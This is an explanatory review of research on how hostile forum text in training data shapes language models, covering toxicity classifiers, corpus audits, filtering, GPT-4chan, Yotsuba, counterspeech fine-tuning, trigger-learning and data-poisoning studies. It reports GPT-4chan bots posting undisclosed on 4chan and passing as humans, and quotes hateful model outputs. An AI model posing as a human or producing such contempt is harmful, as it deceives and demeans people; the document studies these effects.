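# What language models learn from hostile forum arguments in their training data

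## What are hostile forum threads, and how do they get into training data?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing, mostly taken from the web, that includes encyclopaedia articles, news reports and forum discussions. Some of these discussions are hostile threads, which are exchanges marked by insult, mockery, contempt or bad-faith argument (arguing with no intention of being persuaded), with or without slurs. Researchers have asked whether such text affects a model's disposition, meaning how the model tends to behave across many prompts when nobody has asked for that behaviour. For example, it might become ruder, show contempt more readily, or refuse to give way when it is wrong. Researchers have also asked what a developer loses by removing the text. Few experiments isolate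 hostile argument. Most use a stand-in, such as posts from the anonymous message board 4chan, Reddit posts that software has marked as toxic, or popular tweets.

### How developers train a language model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer splits a huge body of text, the corpus, into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next slightly more probable. It does not distinguish good examples from bad ones, so a sneering reply counts as much as a recipe of the same length. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that pretraining may teach a model to imitate many characters, each with stable traits and values, because text is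 easier to predict once the model has inferred what kind of person is writing. If so, those characters presumably include the people who quarrel on forums.

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but has not gone through any later training stage. It can continue the first half of a forum post with a plausible second half. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since either can follow a question on the web. Base models are useful to experimenters because no later training has obscured the effect of the corpus. Some experimenters also use continual pretraining, which means continuing next-token training of an existing model on new text, such as a few million forum posts.

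Post-training covers the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on example prompts and replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the examples are pairs of replies, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Minder and colleagues point out that pretraining supplies the vast majority of the data, while developers usually add the assistant's identity and values only in post-training. They argue that this can leave the values as a thin overlay, though this is partly a case for their own method, which starts earlier.

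### Five kinds of hostility

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a collection of annotated Reddit threads, defines toxic language broadly as any language that conveys hateful, derogatory or offensive ideas. This definition suits a moderator deciding what to take down, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what a model has learned, because it groups together at least five different things.

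Slurs and hate attack people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. An insult, such as "you idiot", attacks an individual. Mockery makes a person or an argument look ridiculous, often through imitation or false praise. Contempt means treating the other person as not worth answering, and it can be polite. Someone arguing in bad faith misstates the other side's position, changes the question or declares victory, without caring whether the claim at issue is true. A single post can do all of these things, but each can also occur alone.

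Suppose a man on a home-repair forum writes that he has read the manufacturer's guide and doubts his damp wall needs a new membrane. Somebody replies, "How lovely that you read the leaflet. Do carry on explaining our trade to us." He asks which part of the guide is wrong. The answer is, "I could tell you, but then somebody would have to explain the explanation." He says he would still like to know. The next reply is, "So he admits he has no idea what he is talking about. Glad we settled that." The first reply mocks him, the second shows contempt, and the third attributes to him an admission he never made. None of them contains a slur, a swearword or a direct insult.

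Research on toxic language offers a partly useful distinction between explicit and implicit toxicity. Explicit toxicity uses words that are almost always toxic. Schouten and colleagues describe two degrees of implicit toxicity, in which people either state something harmful in plain words or state one thing and imply another. Their annotation scheme breaks an implied message into a proposition about somebody and the author's attitude towards it (belief, desire or intent). The remark about explaining the explanation fits this scheme easily, since it implies that another participant has a negative quality and that the author believes so. Bad faith is harder to fit, because even a careful human reader often can't tell from the text whether a writer believes what he writes. When Schouten and colleagues examined apparent disagreements among their annotators, they found that many were defensible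 alternative readings rather than mistakes.

### What a toxicity score measures

A toxicity score is an estimate, usually between 0 and 1, of how rude or abusive a text is. It comes from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. For most of the past decade the standard source was Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. To build it, Jigsaw collected comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, had people label them, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. Users submit a passage, get a score, and choose the cut-off above which they call the passage toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), an early study of toxic output from language models, used a cut-off of 0.5, and other researchers have used 0.7.

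Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, points out that this definition requires both rudeness and a tendency to drive people away, while the raters' instructions allowed either one to suffice. The review also questions whether toxic comments do drive people away. It cites research in which toxic Twitter conversations grew larger and deeper trees of replies than civil ones, and an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. This second objection is serious for forums, because a quarrel that runs to 300 replies has evidently kept some people in the discussion.

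The larger difficulty is that the tool scores each passage in isolation, without accounting for who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Detecting misrepresentation requires comparing a reply with the earlier post, but a classifier that receives only the reply can use only its wording. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that such detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs, and results collected by Hartmann and colleagues support this. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 score against human judgements of incivility was 0.33 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Perspective also misses hate that depends on background knowledge. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Reliance on surface wording also causes false alarms, including on some dialects.

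Researchers also disagree about whether the score is a probability. Gehman and colleagues treat it as one because Jigsaw calibrated the output. Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set in which half of the comments were toxic, unlike any real corpus. If a score *s* is a correct probability in a half-toxic set, then in a corpus where a share *p* is toxic the probability becomes *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 3%, a text that scores 0.9 has about a 22% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 has a 3% chance, the same as a text drawn at random. This assumes that web pages otherwise resemble Jigsaw's comments, which they may not. When Gehman and two co-authors judged 100 web documents by hand, they agreed with the tool 88% of the time, though that figure depends on how many of the 100 were toxic.

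Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to use it to rescore an old corpus.

### Three routes into the training data

Hostile forum threads enter training data mainly through general web crawls. Crawlers collect public threads along with other web pages, so nobody has to choose to include them. Common Crawl is a public archive of such pages, and developers derive cleaner corpora from it, such as C4 and FineWeb. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, report that Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

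Reddit contributes to training data through both the pages its users link to and the comments they write. For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to. Outside researchers rebuilt a similar corpus, OpenWebText, from links in posts with a popularity score of at least 3. Such a corpus contains the linked articles but not the Reddit comments arguing about them. Researchers also use public archives of the comments themselves. *ToxiREX* started with nearly 4.5 million comments from posts about 15 major events, such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. When Schouten and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o screen the conversations for hate speech, it marked about 10% of them. This figure doesn't show how common hate speech is on Reddit in general, because the topics were contentious and language models tend to over-report toxicity.

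The third route is deliberate collection. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) released 134.5 million posts from more than 3.3 million threads on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan. Posting there is anonymous by default, moderators intervene little, and the site permanently deletes each thread about a week after it goes inactive. The team therefore checked the board every five minutes from June 2016 to November 2019 and saved each thread once it had ended. They ran every post that contained text through Perspective, and about 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity and 35% above 0.5 for insult. /pol/ is therefore a concentrated source of hostile text, but an unusual one, full of racist slang and in-jokes. Because slurs and contempt appear together there, it is hard to tell which of them affected a model trained on it.

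### How much toxic text auditors have found

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues carried out the first large-scale audit. They scored the roughly 8 million documents in GPT-2's training corpus and a similar number in OpenWebText, a replica of it. Toxicity scores reached at least 0.5 for 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's corpus and 2.1% in OpenWebText. GPT-2's corpus had about twice the rate even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic communities). By matching web addresses against Reddit archives, the team also traced at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or 3%, to subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). At least 40,000 documents in GPT-2's training data had appeared on the quarantined r/The_Donald. Both counts are lower bounds because the records were incomplete, and they cover linked pages, not comments.

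Later auditors examined corpora in current use with tools other than Perspective. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. Its labels distinguish pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, and they cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and crime. Minder and colleagues graded documents from Dolma 3, an open corpus released in 2025, on a six-point scale of harmfulness. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) examined a 100-million-word corpus meant to approximate what a child hears and reads.

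| Corpus | Auditors | What they counted | Toxic or harmful | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's web corpus | Gehman and colleagues | documents | 4.3% | – |
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | documents | 2.1% | – |
| Common Crawl | Mendu and colleagues | pages | 4.1% | 0.2% (with violence) |
| C4 | Mendu and colleagues | pages | 2.1% | 0.3% (with violence) |
| FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | pages | 3.9% | 0.3% (with violence) |
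| Dolma 3 | Minder and colleagues | documents | 4.7% | – |
| BabyLM | Trhlik and colleagues | sentences | 3.1% | 0.55% |
| 4chan /pol/ | Papasavva and colleagues | posts | 37% | – |

The figures for the web corpora cluster between 2% and 5%, but they agree less than they seem to, because the tools measured different things. The Dolma 3 figure gives the clearest reason for caution, because its classifier raised many false alarms. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-grade 975 documents that the classifier had put in the most severe class. It confirmed that rating for 2.7% of them and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and domain-registration records. The classifier had put 1% of the corpus in that class, so the confirmed share is about 3 documents in 10,000. The researchers did not check how much harmful text the classifier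 had passed as safe.

Estimates of hate vary even more. Altemir Marinas and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages, at least ten times the 0.2% in the table. The 2021 study relied on keywords, which also match news reports and campaigns against hate. Mendu and colleagues count those separately (1.2% of Common Crawl pages), but their labelling misses many hateful or violent pages. It found only 61% of those in a hand-labelled test set. None of the auditors tried to count mockery, contempt or bad faith. Mendu and colleagues give a Reddit thread whose title is an abusive question about conservatives as an example of toxic "ideological harm", which suggests that they count political quarrels, but not as a separate category.

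### How filters work, and what they do to a thread

A toxicity filter is a rule or classifier that removes text judged toxic before training. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts the usual methods into three groups.

A URL filter removes every page from sites on a blocklist. Developers used such lists to filter FineWeb and the training data for Meta's Llama 3. The method takes little compute because it doesn't analyze the text, but Arnett and colleagues note that it mainly removes pornography and leaves in offensive language from ordinary sites. It would not remove a quarrel on a home-repair forum, for example.

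Developers who filter with a word list remove documents that contain forbidden terms. In C4, the best-known case, a single word from a public list of obscenities was enough to exclude a page. For another corpus, ROOTS, developers removed a document only if such words made up a high proportion of it. Word lists don't distinguish between a word's meanings. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, Arnett and colleagues found that "bitch" always referred to a dog or other animal.

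A classifier-based filter scores each document and removes those above a cut-off. For Dolma, a forerunner of Dolma 3, the developers trained small classifiers to recognise hate and sexual content. Companies have also used Perspective. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, an engineering manager at Jigsaw, named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that had used it to check their models' output and reduce harmful training data. A classifier can in principle respond to more than single words, but in practice it reproduces whatever patterns it learned from its training labels. For example, one that Arnett and colleagues tried on old books and newspapers gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters.

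Mendu and colleagues report toxic sexual content on 2.2% of pages in raw Common Crawl, compared with 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, which are both filtered. Toxic hate and violence stands at 0.2% before filtering and 0.3% after. The comparison is rough because the filtered corpora also leave out many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else. Still, the filters seem to have removed much of the pornography and little of the hate. Contempt expressed in clean language would be even harder for them to catch.

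What a model can learn from a thread also depends on whether the training data keeps the posts together in order. A crawled forum page normally contains several posts in order. The /pol/ collection stores one complete thread per line, about 40 posts on average, with replies that point to earlier posts by number. Reddit comments form a branching tree, so turning them into continuous text requires choosing a path through it. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten and colleagues cut each tree into chains in which every comment answers the one before, with a minimum of three comments and a preference for five. A developer could also treat every comment as a separate document. Developers commonly shuffle documents and pack several into one training window (2,048 tokens in the experiments by Minder and colleagues), so each comment would then appear next to unrelated text. The model would still learn to predict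 how a sneer is worded, but it couldn't learn from these documents what kind of remark provokes one, or that a poster who loses a point tends to change the subject.

The result also depends on whether the developer filters threads before or after splitting them into comments. If a developer applies a C4-style word list to whole threads, a single slur removes every post in the thread, including the civil ones. Perspective can instead miss hostility late in a long thread. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so a thread that began politely could pass however it ended. If the developer splits the thread first, the filter removes the comment with the slur but keeps the sarcastic replies around it.

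## Do models trained on hostile forums become ruder?

The simplest way to find out how hostile threads affect a model's tone is to train a model on them and read what it writes. Several developers have done this with text from 4chan, and one research group has tried a milder version with ordinary political comments from Reddit. All of them started with a model that had already finished pretraining, then trained it on the forum text and little or nothing else.

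### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He made it by training GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on the /pol/ collection of about 134.5 million posts. He trained it for one epoch, a single pass through the data, according to the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan* by ykilcher (his username). This was effectively continual pretraining, although Kilcher called it fine-tuning.

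He then connected the model to bots and let them post on /pol/ without telling anyone. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the bots posted about 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods and accounted for roughly a tenth of the board's traffic. Many users took them for people, and some suspected a government agent or a whole team. Empty posts eventually gave the bots away. Users of /pol/ often post a picture with no words, which appeared as an empty post in the text-only training data, so the model learned to produce empty posts too. Kilcher said the model had captured the board's "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever".

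Those 30,000 posts are weak evidence of general rudeness, because each bot was continuing a conversation among /pol/ users, and a model that answers hostile text with hostility may be civil elsewhere. Replies to innocuous prompts are better evidence, and *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) collects several that users reported. One person typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants. Another asked how to get a girlfriend, and the model answered "by taking away the rights of women". That answer contains no slur or swearword, and is better described as contempt than as abuse. A third user entered a harmless tweet and got a racial slur.

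These are anecdotes, and people tend to share the replies that shock them. They also come without GPT-J's answers to the same prompts, so we can't tell how large the change was. The closest thing to a measurement is on the documentation page, where Kilcher describes taking the log probability of a text under GPT-4chan and subtracting its log probability under GPT-J. A positive difference means that training on /pol/ made the text more probable. Kilcher reports that this difference showed promise as a detector of toxic text in initial experiments. If it does detect toxic text, the training raised the probability of toxic text more than that of other text, as one would expect if the model had become ruder.

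### The claim that 4chan made a model more truthful

Kilcher also announced that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". His evidence was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs. In one version, testers give the model a question with four or five answers, only one of them true, and record which answer it gives the highest probability. GPT-4chan did slightly better than GPT-J and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.

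The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, gave the fullest account of why this result doesn't show truthfulness. On the multiple-choice version, all three models did worse than random guessing. GPT-4chan scored 0.225, while guessing gets 0.226. The benchmark's designers chose questions likely to make a model repeat people's misconceptions, so a model that has learned those misconceptions picks the false answer more often than random guessing would. In the designers' own tests, larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. GPT-J's score could therefore rise if training removed some of what it had learned. The Gradient argued that Kilcher's training had probably erased some misconceptions and made the answers more random, and predicted that training GPT-J on random strings would raise its score even more.

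GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. This result is hard to interpret because any answer that doesn't assert something false counts as truthful, including refusals and true remarks unrelated to the question. A model that answered a question about vaccines by complaining about the person asking could score well. The grader was a version of GPT-3 trained to judge truthfulness, and The Gradient doubted that it could judge prose so unlike the answers it had been trained to grade.

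Vee took a kinder view, arguing that if a model this offensive outscores respectable ones, the benchmark is flawed, and that Kilcher made a legitimate contribution by exposing the flaw. Kilcher later said that this had been his point. The Gradient reported no known instance of him presenting the result that way, although Mellor reports that he admitted the benchmark's shortcomings. Vee's criticism of the benchmark is hard to dispute, because a test on which forgetting raises the score can't establish that a model has learned to tell the truth.

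### Yotsuba and the reversal

frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a later model built on the same idea. Its developers took Qwen 2.5 7B, a newer and much stronger open model, and continued its pretraining on more than 2 million threads from a cleaned version of the same /pol/ collection. They then ran a set of standard tests on the model before and after.

| Test | What it covers | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba | Change |
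|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 56.33 | 48.54 | −7.79 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 74.25 | 72.44 | −1.81 |
| GSM8K | school word problems in maths | 79.83 | 75.89 | −3.94 |
| Minerva maths | harder maths problems | 36.30 | 27.78 | −8.52 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 36.28 | 37.50 | +1.22 |

On tone, frzr-labs say only that the model consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang, topics and formatting. They give no toxicity score. Their closest result is from CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped one of two nearly identical sentences. That share rose from 66.5% to 68.9%, a small change for a test of about 1,500 pairs, and favoring stereotypes is different from being rude to the user.

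The TruthfulQA result was the opposite of Kilcher's. frzr-labs infer that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire makes a model worse at identifying facts. Two models trained on nearly the same posts moved in opposite directions, which refutes the general rule that training on 4chan makes a model more truthful. It is much less clear whether the result supports the opposite rule, that such training makes a model less truthful.

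For one thing, frzr-labs used a different version of the test. In theirs, each question comes with several true and several false answers, and the score is the share of the model's probability that falls on the true ones:

score = P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)]

A model that guessed at random would score about the proportion of listed answers that are true. Qwen 2.5 probably started above that level, whereas GPT-J started below it on the version of the test Kilcher publicised. If long training on forum posts only pushes a model towards guessing, GPT-J's score should rise and Qwen's should fall, and neither change would be evidence about whether /pol/ teaches falsehoods.

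The maths scores make forgetting even more plausible. Minerva maths fell further than TruthfulQA, and conspiracy theories seem unlikely to make a model worse at algebra. But MMLU also tests factual knowledge and barely fell, so general forgetting of facts doesn't fully explain the drop on misconceptions, and frzr-labs may be partly right. Training a second copy of Qwen on an equal quantity of civil forum posts would help separate the two explanations. The 1.22-point gain on GPQA amounts to only five or six of the test's 448 questions, so it needs no explanation.

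Both models also learned from conversations with the images missing. Many /pol/ threads depend on an image, and the replies make no sense without it. frzr-labs kept these threads to preserve the size of the corpus and suspect that they are a strong source of incoherence in Yotsuba's writing. The missing images also led Kilcher's bots to produce the empty posts that exposed them. Some of what looks like a /pol/ poster's contempt for relevance may therefore result from the missing images.

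The choice of board matters too. Most of the slurs and conspiracy theories in these experiments come from /pol/, and a model trained on the rest of 4chan might pick up the site's abrasive manner without them. v2ray's *GPT4chan Series Release* describes two such models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B with posts mostly from 2023 and none from /pol/. The release reports no measurements of their tone, which has yet to be compared with that of models trained on /pol/.

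### Ordinary political comments

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test. The researchers wanted a model to write good, polite counterspeech, which is a reply to a toxic comment that challenges it or tries to calm things down. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been through instruction training, so they were training an assistant rather than a base model. They told the model to act as a subreddit moderator and respond briefly and respectfully to each of 128 toxic comments from five subreddits about US politics.

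In some versions they first trained the model on MultiCONAN, a set of 500 curated pairs, each containing a hateful message and a considered rebuttal. In others they added a random sample of comments and replies from the same five subreddits, hoping that the model's writing would fit in better there. The paper gives the size of this sample as about 7,500 pairs in one place and about 5,000 in another. Although nobody selected these pairs for hostility, 19.4% of them scored above 0.5 on Perspective, compared with 5.0% of the pairs in MultiCONAN.

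| Training data | Replies scoring above 0.5 | Average toxicity score | Replies with no sign of moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0% | 0.05 | 0% |
| MultiCONAN | 0.8% | 0.12 | 82.8% |
| MultiCONAN and Reddit pairs | 13.3% | 0.18 | 80.5% |

The number of toxic replies out of 128 went from 0 to 1 to 17. With so few replies, the true rate for the Reddit-trained model could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 20%, but it is clearly higher than without the Reddit pairs. The average score changed much less than the count because most replies stayed mild. A minority became as toxic as the comments they were meant to answer, even though the prompt had asked for respect. One of these joked about killing children so that they couldn't grow up to vote for Democrats.

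Cima and colleagues consider three explanations. One is that the model might have had too many instructions. They rule this out by giving the tuned and untuned models the same instructions and context, including the earlier conversation and the user's past comments. The untuned model always wrote something recognisable as moderation, while the tuned one failed to do so in 90.6% of cases. Another is that the model may have been copying the user it was replying to. But among the Reddit-trained versions, toxic replies were slightly less common when the model was given that user's past comments (7.6%) than when it wasn't (9.9%).

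The researchers favour an explanation based on register, the style of language that suits a social role. A moderator addresses the offender, appeals to a norm and asks for something, while a commenter just joins in. Training on MultiCONAN had already stopped the model from sounding like a moderator, because the rebuttals in that dataset argue with a message without addressing its writer. Training on the Reddit pairs then made the model sound like a participant, and some participants in political threads are abusive. The versions trained on Reddit pairs moved closer to the 128 toxic comments in sentence structure and other linguistic features, while versions trained on the other material did not. The typical result was a short, harmless remark such as "I think it's more about the color than anything else", which does nothing to calm a quarrel. On this account, the toxic replies are the extreme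 end of a general shift towards sounding like an ordinary participant.

*Generative Data Refinement*, a 2025 study, used a language model to rewrite pairs of /pol/ messages without the toxicity, then fine-tuned a small model, Flash 8B, on the cleaned pairs. Gemini Pro 1.5 almost always recognised the original model's replies as machine-written, but it failed to recognise the fine-tuned model's replies 31% of the time. A model can evidently pick up the manner of forum users from text without their abuse, so a change in style and a rise in toxicity should be measured separately.

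The counterspeech result also has weaknesses. Cima and colleagues never trained on the Reddit pairs without MultiCONAN, so the experiment shows only what the pairs add to a model that had already stopped sounding like a moderator. They attribute toxic output to the Reddit pairs alone, but a third dataset, made up of people's interventions against hate speech on Reddit, raised the average toxicity score more across the whole experiment. It was the cleanest of the three datasets, with only 1.5% of its pairs above the threshold, yet a model trained on it and shown the user's past comments gave toxic replies 5.5% of the time. Perspective's scoring may partly explain this, since a reply that scolds somebody for a word will often repeat it.

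A rise in toxicity after fine-tuning also may not come from hostile content. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared an instruction-trained Llama model with versions that outside developers had tuned for other purposes. A version tuned for German produced fewer toxic outputs than the original, and a Chinese chat version produced more. Cima and colleagues partly guard against this problem by including a model tuned only on MultiCONAN. GPT-4chan and Yotsuba have no such safeguard, although GPT-4chan's replies are so close to the board's style that another cause is hard to believe.

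The most important limit is that all 128 comments were toxic. Models tend to match the tone of the prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 had a toxicity probability above 98% on toxic prompts, which usually means the probability that at least one of several continuations is toxic. Their responses to non-toxic prompts were generally civil. The Reddit-trained model may therefore have become more likely to answer toxic comments rudely without becoming ruder in response to ordinary requests. Testing whether it is ruder in general would require non-toxic prompts as well.

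### Concentrated and diluted exposure

All of these experiments use concentrated forum text. This probably matters, because hostile threads are only a small part of the huge mixture used to pretrain a commercial model.

A language model could know exactly how to sneer and still hardly ever do it unprompted. A model that had learned its training mixture perfectly would, in effect, estimate what kind of source a text came from and continue it accordingly. If 1% of the mixture were hostile threads, an opening equally common in hostile and civil text would leave the chance of a hostile source at 1%. An opening 200 times as common in hostile threads would change the odds from 1:99 to 200:99, which is a chance of about 67%. If the entire mixture were hostile threads, the chance would be 100% whatever the opening, and the model could continue even "hi" with a rant about immigrants. Real models only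 approximate this, and one trained first on the web and then on /pol/ keeps some of its earlier habits.

There is some evidence that a model's tone depends on cues in the prompt. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) sampled 4,096 texts from each of several pretrained models, with and without the web address of English Wikipedia at the start. The address lowered the average toxicity of the output, even in a model with ordinary pretraining. The effect was stronger in a model trained on documents preceded by their source's address. Starting a prompt with the opening posts of a flame war presumably makes the output more toxic.

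Diluting hostile text with other text may not make it harmless. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a kind of bird and the assistant gives a name that went out of use after the 1830s. When Michael asked other questions, at most 10% of the models' answers sounded like the 19th century. The researchers then added 20,000 similar examples in which other users got modern bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in one model and 77.3% in another, while other users still rarely got old-fashioned answers.

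They explain this with a simple regression in which the strength of the trait is *a* if the task is present plus *b* if the trigger, Michael's name, is present. In the original 600 examples the task and trigger always occur together, so the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. The added examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which forces *a* towards zero, so *b* has to account for the whole trait. The model then associates the old-fashioned voice with Michael.

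A web corpus could in principle provide the same contrast, because hostile threads share features such as layout or slang, and the corpus also contains many civil threads about the same subjects. Diluting the hostile threads with civil ones might teach a model to be hostile specifically where those features appear. This is only an analogy, since Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning on artificial data with a deliberate trigger. In their main experiment, where the trait was answering in German, the contrast worked best when the clean examples closely resembled the ones showing the trait. Still, their result means that a low average toxicity score on neutral prompts wouldn't rule out that a model had learned hostility from a diluted corpus.

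Few experiments vary the share of bad text during pretraining, and some of those use text that isn't hostile. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixed different amounts of gibberish and wrong-language text into C4 and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage depended on model size and how far training had progressed, so a result from a small model early in training may not carry over to a large one. The experiment did not test whether models became ruder. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) used toxic Reddit text in continual pretraining, but to test a way for models to learn from such text without learning to write it.

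The most direct evidence comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They pretrained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on C4 with 4chan making up between 0% and 25% of the data, and the base model's output grew more toxic as that share rose. They held the amount of clean text constant, so a shortage of civil examples can't explain the increase. But even the smallest share of 4chan they added was 5%. If 37% of that was toxic, as on /pol/ generally, toxic posts made up nearly 2% of the training text, several times the 0.2–0.3% of web pages that auditors marked as hateful or violent. As with GPT-4chan and Yotsuba, the experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the insults from that of the slurs.

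## Do they also become contemptuous or stubborn?

Contempt and stubbornness are harder to measure than rudeness. Toxicity classifiers often miss polite contempt, and refusing to give way is a fault only when the other person is right. Researchers have studied contempt with personality questionnaires, and stubbornness by arguing with models to see whether they change their answers. The training data in these studies resembles hostile argument even less than 4chan does. The main study of contempt used popular tweets, the closest study of agreement used Reddit threads, and most tests of stubbornness used finished models without examining their training data.

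### The "Brain Rot" experiment

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on trivial but engaging text damages a model. The study drew on a million public Twitter posts and defined junk in two ways, neither based on hostility. Under the first, junk tweets were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total), while control tweets were long (over 100 tokens) and had no likes, shares or replies. Under the second, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by content, and junk meant conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and boasts about an enviable life.

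The researchers then continued pretraining four models, all of them already assistants, on 1.22 million tokens of junk tweets, the same amount of control tweets, or a mixture of the two. Each model was trained three times on its text, which was roughly the length of ten novels. The researchers then gave the models a short round of supervised fine-tuning so that they would still follow instructions.

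The researchers measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses what to do in concrete situations. It covers five ordinary traits and three "dark" ones: psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse), narcissism (self-importance) and Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people). TRAIT has no score for contempt, and the closest measures are high psychopathy and low agreeableness. The scores below, out of 100, are for Llama 3 8B, the model that changed most.

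| Trait | No tweets | Long, unpopular | Short, popular | High-quality content | Junk content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 88.8 |

Training on short, popular tweets raised the model's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7, while control training raised it to 39.7. Agreeableness fell to 64.3, compared with 75.3 after control training.

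### Was hostility the cause?

About half of the rise in psychopathy occurred without junk. Training on the control text, long tweets that nobody had liked or shared, raised the score by 37.5 points, and replacing those tweets with junk added another 36. The original model had gone through the same round of SFT, so SFT can't explain the increase. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk. It was 29.4 with half junk and half control text, lower than with no junk, but 74.1 with 80% junk.

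Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on C4 and on randomly chosen tweets, but they reported only reasoning, retrieval and safety results for these versions. A personality score for the C4 version would have shown whether further pretraining on ordinary web pages also makes this model look callous.

The other three models showed no comparable jump:

| Model | Psychopathy: no tweets | Control | Junk | Agreeableness: no tweets | Control | Junk |
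|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 55.9 | 81.8 | 79.2 |

The headline figure of 75.7 comes from one model. In Qwen 3 4B, psychopathy scores fell sharply whichever tweets the model was trained on. The most consistent result was smaller. Agreeableness was lower after junk than after control text in all four models, by 11 points in Llama and by 2 or 3 in the others.

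The junk tweets were also not very hostile. In a sample of 5,000 tweets from each set, an open toxicity classifier gave the short, popular tweets an average toxicity score of 0.052 and the control tweets 0.031. The average insult scores were 0.013 and 0.003. Both sets were far milder than /pol/. The two sets differed more in negative sentiment (0.175 against 0.058), which includes gloom and complaint as well as abuse.

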